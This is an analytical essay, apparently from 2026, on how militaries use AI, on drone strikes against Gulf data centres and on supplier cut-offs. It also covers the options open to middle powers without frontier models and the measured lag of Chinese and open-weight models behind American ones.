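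Ukraine uses AI mostly at the other end of the process, on the weapon. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian firms fit drones with a small processor that keeps them on the chosen target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Taking the middle of each range, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from

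1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 to 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3.

These rates come from people close to the Ukrainian programme, and results surely vary with weather, jamming and crew skill. But Ukraine has the data and organisation to make such rates believable. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone video, and Kyiv had made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. In January 2026 it opened a secure facility, built with Palantir, where developers can train models on battlefield data. Horowitz's theory explains the Ukrainian case well, because the hardware was cheap and the war made it hard for officers to defend old habits.

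China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nearly all the evidence about its forces comes from documents. In October 2025 Reuters examined Chinese tenders, patents and research papers and found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had also advertised a self-driving support vehicle that used a DeepSeek model. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. The tenders show only what the military wants to buy, and the speed claim does not establish that the system's assessments are accurate.

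| Military | Claim | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI helped strike over 1,000 targets in a day | US officials |
| United States | Language models make targeting five times faster | One anonymous US official |
| United States | Claude supported strike planning in Iran | Unnamed people, through the press |
| Ukraine | Onboard guidance raises hits to 70–80 per cent | People close to the Ukrainian programme |
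| China | Units are seeking systems based on DeepSeek | Chinese procurement records |
| China | Planning falls from 48 hours to 48 seconds | The system's own developers |
| China | DeepSeek willingly helps the military | A US official, in 2025 |

On this evidence, the United States leads in using AI to run large operations, and Ukraine leads in cheap guidance that works despite jamming. China's position is unknown because nobody has seen its command systems work in combat, though it has the civilian AI industry and the factories to catch up quickly in drones.

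### A thousand targets and no victory

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the operation's first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Software doesn't explain all of that increase, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and months of preparation, and Israel was a partner in the operation.

The pace then slowed, and the total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He is right that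 finding targets faster helps less as the valuable ones run out. But AI may still have been useful, since the United States might have lost more aircraft and lives in the same war without it.

Speed also leaves less time to check each target, and using AI to save staff reduces that time further. A cell of 20 people working 12 hours each has 240 person-hours, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A cell of 2,000 would have 24 person-hours for each. These figures are only illustrative, because planners prepare many targets before a war and the size of CENTCOM's staff isn't public.

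On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. More than two dozen current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

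Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials also blamed the rushed timetable and cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from a British defence institute, calls Minab a human error, because the historical data were wrong and people had failed to check them. That is true but too simple, because staff who trust a system to find inconsistencies will look for fewer themselves. The software can therefore contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that nothing published shows an AI system choosing the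 school on its own. The 2019 note had not been moved into the right database, and more chips or a better model would not have changed that.

### Drones against Amazon

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services failed or ran badly, and Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments.

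Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into several availability zones, groups of data centres that should not fail together. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400. An enemy who wants the service down aims at several zones at once, so the failures are no longer independent and the calculation is worthless. Two of the three Emirati zones went offline on the first day, and Bahrain lost a second zone in April.

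In September Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its zones in the Emirates. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, but some data stored only at the damaged sites are gone. Amazon promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Copies abroad can save a company's data or a model's weights, but customers still need other chips to run their work.

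The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it targeted Amazon's Bahrain data centre because the company supported the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Iran is the only source for that motive. Amazon hosts Maven, as RUSI notes, but no public evidence shows that Maven runs in the Gulf data centres. The known damage was to civilian customers, and the Pentagon hasn't said whether the strikes affected its operations.

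The larger target, the Emirates' 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, is still under construction. The Emirates planned it as a single site of 26 square kilometres. Its first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the campus. Six people told Reuters that the government was now revising the plan and considering air defences and underground halls. Four of them said it would probably spread the data centres around the country. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* also quotes G42, the Emirati company in charge, as saying that work was progressing as planned.

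Iran's Shahed drones cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each. At the higher price, a thousand would cost $50 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the price of Stargate's first phase, and if air defences stopped 99 per cent of them, ten would still get through. Spreading the chips across several sites limits what those ten can destroy, but each site then needs its own power and protection. Dispersed sites would also suit inference better than frontier training, because it is harder to train one large model across distant buildings than to answer users' questions from them.

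Iran could put these data centres out of service even though it owned no part of them and had no legal authority over them. This makes hosting less valuable to a state within range of an enemy's drones. The strikes had little effect on American AI capacity as a whole, most of which is in the United States. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

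### Starlink off Crimea

States at war also depend on foreign companies for communications and images, without which even a good AI model has little to work with. In the best-known case, which is often misreported, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian warships in Crimea in September 2022, steering them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

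Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol. Isaacson accepted the correction and said the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that the service reached Crimea. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) uses the corrected version, in which Musk decided not to activate the service.

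Musk's reasons are less clear. He said at first that he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later that US sanctions forbade service in Crimea without government approval. If the sanctions were decisive, the US government shares responsibility. Most of the detail comes from Musk.

In a separate incident that month, Musk reportedly ordered Starlink cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive, and troops lost contact with their drones, according to three people cited by Reuters in July 2025. This would be the more serious incident if true, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 the company used the same power to help Ukraine. It blocked unregistered terminals at Kyiv's request, and Russian units that had relied on smuggled ones lost their connections.

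### Planet Labs and the images of Iran

Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, restricted access to its images at the US government's request. Early in the Iran war it delayed images of the region by 96 hours, and then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers it would withhold them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The government had asked all satellite image providers to do this, and Planet's email, quoted in The Free Press Journal, describes the request as voluntary. However, American satellite licences let the government order such limits, so refusing might have made little difference.

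According to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), Planet Labs said the earlier 14-day delay was meant to keep adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. The concern is reasonable because recent images help an enemy aim missiles and see what they hit. But journalists and neutral governments also lost access. Commercial images had helped outsiders establish that the Minab school was separate from the base, and similar checks on later strikes became harder.

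European and Chinese companies also photograph the region, and Planet still releases some images case by case, so Gupta goes too far in saying the world was left to understand the war through "US-approved facts". But a government whose intelligence service depended on Planet would still have needed another supplier, new contracts and software that could process different images, all during a war. Ukraine faced the same problem in March 2025, when Washington suspended Ukrainian access to a US government service that supplied images from the American company Maxar.

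A military cannot stockpile live connections or current satellite images, so it loses access to them as soon as a supplier cuts it off. It can protect itself with a second supplier that it has already connected and tested, or with its own satellites.

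## What can states without a frontier model do?

Most of the world's rich countries have no frontier model of their own. Analysts call such states middle powers, and usually include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada, India, the Gulf monarchies and the members of the European Union. Short of building a frontier model, a middle power can try to make the United States less willing to cut it off by bargaining with a chokepoint it controls, hosting American data centres or signing access contracts. Or it can prepare to manage without American models by building national models, relying on open weights or pooling computing capacity with other states. If every American model went offline, only the second approach would leave a country with something to run. This happened on a small scale in June 2026, when a US order took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide.

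### National programmes and what they import

By mid-2026, governments in 67 countries and the European Union were backing 184 "sovereign AI" projects, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS found only one such project for January 2023. A project counts if it serves national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China.

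Many of these efforts are small. Forty per cent of the countries back only one project each, and India, which has the most, has 11. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment to the Emirates and Japan, though that total mixes announced plans with money already spent.

A typical project builds a data centre inside the country and equips it with American chips. Infrastructure made up four-fifths of the projects launched in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects CNAS tracks, and its true share is probably higher, because some project descriptions don't name the chip. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that developers had used Nvidia chips to train 92 per cent of sovereign language models, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

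The base models are often foreign too. Of the 25 projects that disclose which published model they adapted, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were rarely used before 2025 but are now used in six countries. The French developer Mistral offers a European alternative, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* finds that the use of its models as a base for new national models levelled off in 2025.

Depending on foreign chips is a more serious problem than depending on downloaded foreign models. A government can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely, but its chips wear out and become outdated, and to replace them it needs an American product and often an American licence.

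About 40 per cent of national model projects now train from scratch. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3. South Korea's A.X K1, with 519 billion, is one of the larger ones. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom did the main training on 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips over about 73 days. With an average of 1,280 chips and an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each, that would cost

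1,280 × 73 × 24 × $3 ≈ $6.7 million.

Failed experiments, data and salaries would add a good deal to the cost, but a phone company can evidently afford to train a national model, though not to keep up with the frontier. CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for particular jobs. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Llama Scout.

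### The Gulf's trade of money and energy for chips

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, land and cheap energy, and they want chips. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center that is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would operate the data center with the American cloud company Oracle, using Nvidia's chips. The land and buildings are therefore Emirati, but the operators and the main models are American. The Emirates also have their own open-weight models, called Falcon.

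Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres, buys Nvidia chips for them and develops Arabic-language models. It also wants American companies as tenants, and in November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI.

Both companies need American licences for their chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each of them to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Epoch AI's cluster list puts 100,000 of the similar GB200 at about 240 megawatts, so such a batch needs

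35,000 / 100,000 × 240 ≈ 84 megawatts,

about a twelfth of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt. Washington would have to approve many more shipments, to G42 or to American companies, before the site is full, and it can attach new conditions to each.

The Gulf states also make political concessions. G42's chief executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In May 2025 the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.

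Much less was running by late 2026 than these announcements suggest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a data appendix to a scenario about Europe's decline, lists plans for 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. The Abu Dhabi campus was still under construction, and the government has reportedly been revising its plan since the Iranian drone strikes. CNAS does list an Emirati government cloud as operating. Oracle runs it in Abu Dhabi with a little over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.05 per cent of a world stock of 20 million.

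In return, the Gulf states get income, earlier access to chips, and billions of dollars' worth of American business on sites where they control the power supply, but no right to use American models.

### Chokepoints and promises

States that supply something American AI companies can't do without may be able to negotiate better terms. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the right strategy depends partly on how fast the best models will improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or published alternatives. Together these two unknowns give four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

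In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI advances quickly and rivals stay far behind the leading developers. More compute gives these developers much better models, and they stop rivals from copying them through distillation, while export controls keep China behind in chips. American security agencies then push to restrict access to the best models, and middle powers need leverage over the United States to keep their access. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

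The size of the gap also determines how useful a fallback is. If a published model can do nine-tenths of the work that a country gives to American models, a cut-off puts a tenth of that work at risk. If it can do only half, the other half is at risk, and the country has more reason to pay for guarantees.

Winter-Levy and colleagues are probably right about the value of a chokepoint. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in part of the supply chain, as one of four approaches. But few governments can act on this advice. ASML and the Korean memory makers took decades to become irreplaceable, and a country that starts now has to guess which part of the supply chain will matter by the time it succeeds.

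Chokepoints also take effect slowly. A Dutch embargo on new lithography machines would not have affected American AI during the 18 days that the June order lasted, because it takes months to install a machine and months more to make chips with it. The threat of an embargo has to work in advance, which requires officials in Washington to consider the Netherlands before they act. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, writes in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the administration never seriously considered the effects on allies, who lost access as "mere collateral damage". Leverage can't deter a government from causing harm it hasn't considered, though it might persuade that government to stop sooner.

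Access contracts have a similar weakness. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model less than two weeks before the June order, but it could not guarantee that access because the Commerce Department could forbid it.

A promise from Washington itself would be worth more. The pitch to allies at the G7 in 2026 was that the United States would reserve frontier models for "trusted partners", according to The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*. But Washington could withdraw that status or demand something in return. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

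### Independence in selected layers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea would accept dependence in some layers and build alternatives in others. Members would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, and each would keep control of its own applications. The coalition would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers care which country's law governs the operator. It would still use American chips, as well as Chinese open-weight models where they were safe and cheap. The aim is to prevent any single supplier from being able to stop the coalition's most important systems.

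The suggested starting point is Noetra, a Japanese venture that is developing models for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Its planned cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and Brookings acknowledges that this would leave Noetra dependent on American export policy. Stockpiles of chips and software that can move between suppliers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

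Money is the larger obstacle. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds offer tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors. The combined €30 billion (about $35 billion) would buy about 1.2 gigawatts at the price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, which will cost $30 billion.

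Procurement looks more promising. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1 per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the tender, and it would come every year. Firm orders also commit a supplier to deliver a product. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had customers waiting and a company responsible for delivery, with the European cloud project Gaia-X, which had a standards association and never produced a competitor to the American hyperscalers.

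Brookings and the Carnegie researchers disagree about chokepoints. Brookings doesn't want the coalition to use lithography machines or memory to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation it is trying to avoid. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Brookings still expects mutual dependence to restrain Washington, and that dependence can work as a threat even if no one states it.

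### Joining the American supply chain

Investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff wrote the *Europe 2031* scenario, in which Europe fails to find a place in the AI economy and ends up poor and politically irrelevant. Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* summarises the proposed remedy as "leverage through indispensability". Europe would build data centres at wartime speed with American cloud companies in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. *Europe 2031* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

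Europe has about 5 per cent of that compute, and the scenario's authors want 15 per cent by 2031. They expect a world total of 373 gigawatts by then, so Europe would need

0.15 × 373 ≈ 56 gigawatts,

compared with the 21 they expect on present plans. At Stargate UAE's price, the extra 35 gigawatts would cost over $1 trillion.

The argument equates hosting compute with owning it. If the new data centres belong to American cloud companies, European governments can only switch them off. Threatening to switch off a seventh of the world's AI compute would be serious, but carrying out the threat would also shut down services that European businesses rely on. Frederike adds that the scenario dramatises the consequences of doing nothing but omits those of acting on a mistaken forecast. Europe could spend billions and end up more dependent on three American cloud providers.

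Leicht has moved between several positions. In *a roadmap for ai middle powers*, he argued in early 2025 that economic ties would be enough while AI remained mainly civilian, but that countries would need strategic leverage once security agencies took an interest. In a later essay, *Alliance Engine*, he proposed combining American models with European industry. Factories have data and expertise that AI developers lack, so joint ventures would give each side something it could not easily replace. According to Caffarra's critical summary in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), European governments would encourage such ventures with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data.

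Leicht himself raised a good objection to this in June. He called leverage and mutual dependence "our best shot", but also wrote that no economic incentive truly binds the present US administration. If he is right about that, and frontier models are as important as he fears, only a frontier model of their own would make middle powers safe. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Each year's share, $125 billion, is less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026, but more than ten times the public money in the EU's gigafactory tender.

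### Caffarra's reply

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks the joint ventures would repeat Europe's experience in cloud computing, where it came to depend on American companies. Once a factory and a model depend on each other, she expects the American side to control the combined product, which would extend Europe's dependence to manufacturing. She wants Europe to build its own compute and software, and she rejects the term "middle power" because she thinks it casts Europe as a supplicant.

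Economists call this a hold-up problem. Suppose a factory and an AI developer create value V together each year. Without the other, the factory would earn a and the developer b. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the factory gets

a + (V − a − b) / 2.

Let V be 100. At first the factory could earn 70 by switching to another model, while the developer could earn only 10 elsewhere. The factory therefore gets 70 plus half of the remaining 20, or 80. Some years later, its production line is built around the developer's system, and it would earn only 20 without it. The developer has meanwhile learned from the factory's data and could earn 40 by selling to its competitors. The factory now gets 20 plus half of the remaining 40, or 40 in total. That is half as much as before, though V is still 100.

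Leicht replies that the developer would be locked in as well. If the developer can't reuse what it has learned, its alternative stays at 10 and the factory gets 55. These numbers are invented to illustrate the dispute, which depends on how well each side could do without the other. The factory does better if it keeps its data, can take its adapted model elsewhere and has tested a substitute. European firms can secure some of this by contract if they insist on it before they integrate, while they still have the stronger position.

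Caffarra's diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy, a European stack. The stack would run on Nvidia chips for years, as nearly every other national programme does, and would need far more money than European governments have so far offered. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects more to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for the latest models than to the belief that it must have them. A factory owner could agree with her on this and still rent an American model.

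### The day after a cut-off

Suppose that at midnight all closed American models stop serving foreigners, while chips already delivered and American clouds keep working.

| Strategy | What still works the next day | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| National model and data centre | The national model, for as many users as the chips can serve | Work that needs a frontier model |
| Hosting American data centres | Local or open-weight models, on chips the host controls | The tenants' models |
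| Chokepoint | Nothing new; retaliation takes months to hurt | All American models |
| Pooling | Any shared model that already exists | Noetra's broad model and the EU gigafactories, both due around 2028 |
| Open weights | Downloaded models, on local or rented chips | Software that nobody has tested with them |
| Access contract | Any copy the customer can run offline | Everything the supplier runs itself |
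| Joint ventures with American developers | Production lines with a tested substitute | Lines built around the lost model |

Serving ordinary chatbot users takes surprisingly little hardware. The Emirates have about 6.6 million AI users. If each goes through 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and an H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second, they need

(6,600,000 × 20,000) / (28,800 × 1,000) ≈ 4,600 chips.

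The Oracle-run cloud in Abu Dhabi has about twice that capacity. If automated agents raise use to a million tokens a day per person, meeting demand would take about 230,000 chips, far more than that cloud has. A country can therefore back up its chatbots fairly cheaply, but it can't do the same for an economy that has handed much of its office work to agents.

The Emirates could lose even this fallback if Washington extended the order to cloud companies, because Oracle would have to stop too. American companies sell many kinds of "sovereign" cloud, which differ in how well they would withstand such an order. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, while Microsoft sells governments software that runs cut off from outside networks, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. A cloud that an American company runs from a local building might not survive the wider order, while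 a disconnected system would keep running but get no updates.

For most governments, the best protection they can afford is therefore a published model that has been tested on the work they need done and runs on chips their own staff control. This would keep the Ticino translators working without interruption, but it would be less help to a bank's security team, which has to find the flaws in its software before attackers with a newer model do.

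## How quickly do other states catch up with the leading models?

In tests published in 2026, the best Chinese models usually roughly matched the best American models from four to eight months earlier. Models that other countries have built from scratch are much further behind. A government cut off from American models that fell back on a Chinese open-weight model would therefore lose only some months of progress. China also has far fewer chips than the United States to run its models on, which for some purposes matters more than the lag in model quality.

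### How to measure a lag

An evaluator scores both countries' models on the same tests, then looks up when the leader first reached the follower's present score. If the follower releases a model on date D, and T is the earliest date on which one of the leader's models scored at least as high, then

lag = D − T.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb (2026), applies this to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, scored 51. It reached that level 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

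This lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. The lag also grows between releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September as American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A developer that releases a model every six months, and is four months behind on release day, is ten months behind just before its next release and seven months behind on average.

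That may explain an oddity in the figures from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. From January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reports, and at that rate 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

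Lags of "four months" and "seven months" can describe the same distance. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, a spread equal to more than two months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between lags means little.

### The lags measured in 2026

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

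The US Commerce Department's CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI judged DeepSeek similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older. To put models from different years on one scale, CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

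Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek five. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than a seven-month-old model that had been below the frontier, so AISI's range understates DeepSeek's lag. However, AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models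 in general.

The gap may have widened again since then. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months on similar tasks.

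| Follower | Tests | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Barry |

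CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it chose tests to make Chinese models look bad. It also ran DeepSeek on chips it rented itself and reproduced the company's published score on a science test, so a badly configured server is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Why user votes show a smaller gap

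On 18 July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It had overtaken Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published five days later, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

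The two results are compatible. Arena shows users a pair of anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. When both models can do the job, taste decides. Suppose that only a fifth of requests are hard, that the stronger model wins 90 per cent of those, and that the two split the rest evenly. The stronger model then wins

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

of all votes, which looks like a narrow lead.

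Easy benchmarks hide differences in the same way. Questions from published benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show both problems.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |
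| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2 semi-private) | No | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

The hacking challenges are public but difficult, and the gap on them is as wide as on the unpublished tests, so difficulty probably matters at least as much as secrecy. Developers also choose which results to publish, and on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, its model was only two months behind.

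In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 3 per cent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with an American score of 83.4. DeepSeek therefore missed 18.9 points against 16.6, or 14 per cent more. Converting either percentage into months would require knowing when American models first scored 81.

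User votes and everyday tests are still useful to a company that wants ordinary work done cheaply. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. The paper also warns against using the same benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Nearly all the models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to separate those of 2026.

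### What followers get from the leader

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had kept most details of its method secret, but just knowing that an approach works helps a follower avoid many failed experiments. Published papers help developers in both the United States and China. DeepSeek described its training methods, so American developers could learn from them too.

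Better algorithms shorten the lag because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer with 10,000 chips could match a model that the leader trained on 30,000 chips a year earlier, without buying any more.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct way to catch up. The answers provide worked examples of correct code and sound reasoning, which a follower would otherwise have to get from paid experts or long trial and error. They are also cheap. At Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers cost $250,000. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories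 deny that their progress comes from distillation.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible, since the public versions of American models block many hacking requests and would provide few examples to learn from. But the results may also be weak simply because hacking tests are hard, and outsiders can't inspect Moonshot's training data to find out.

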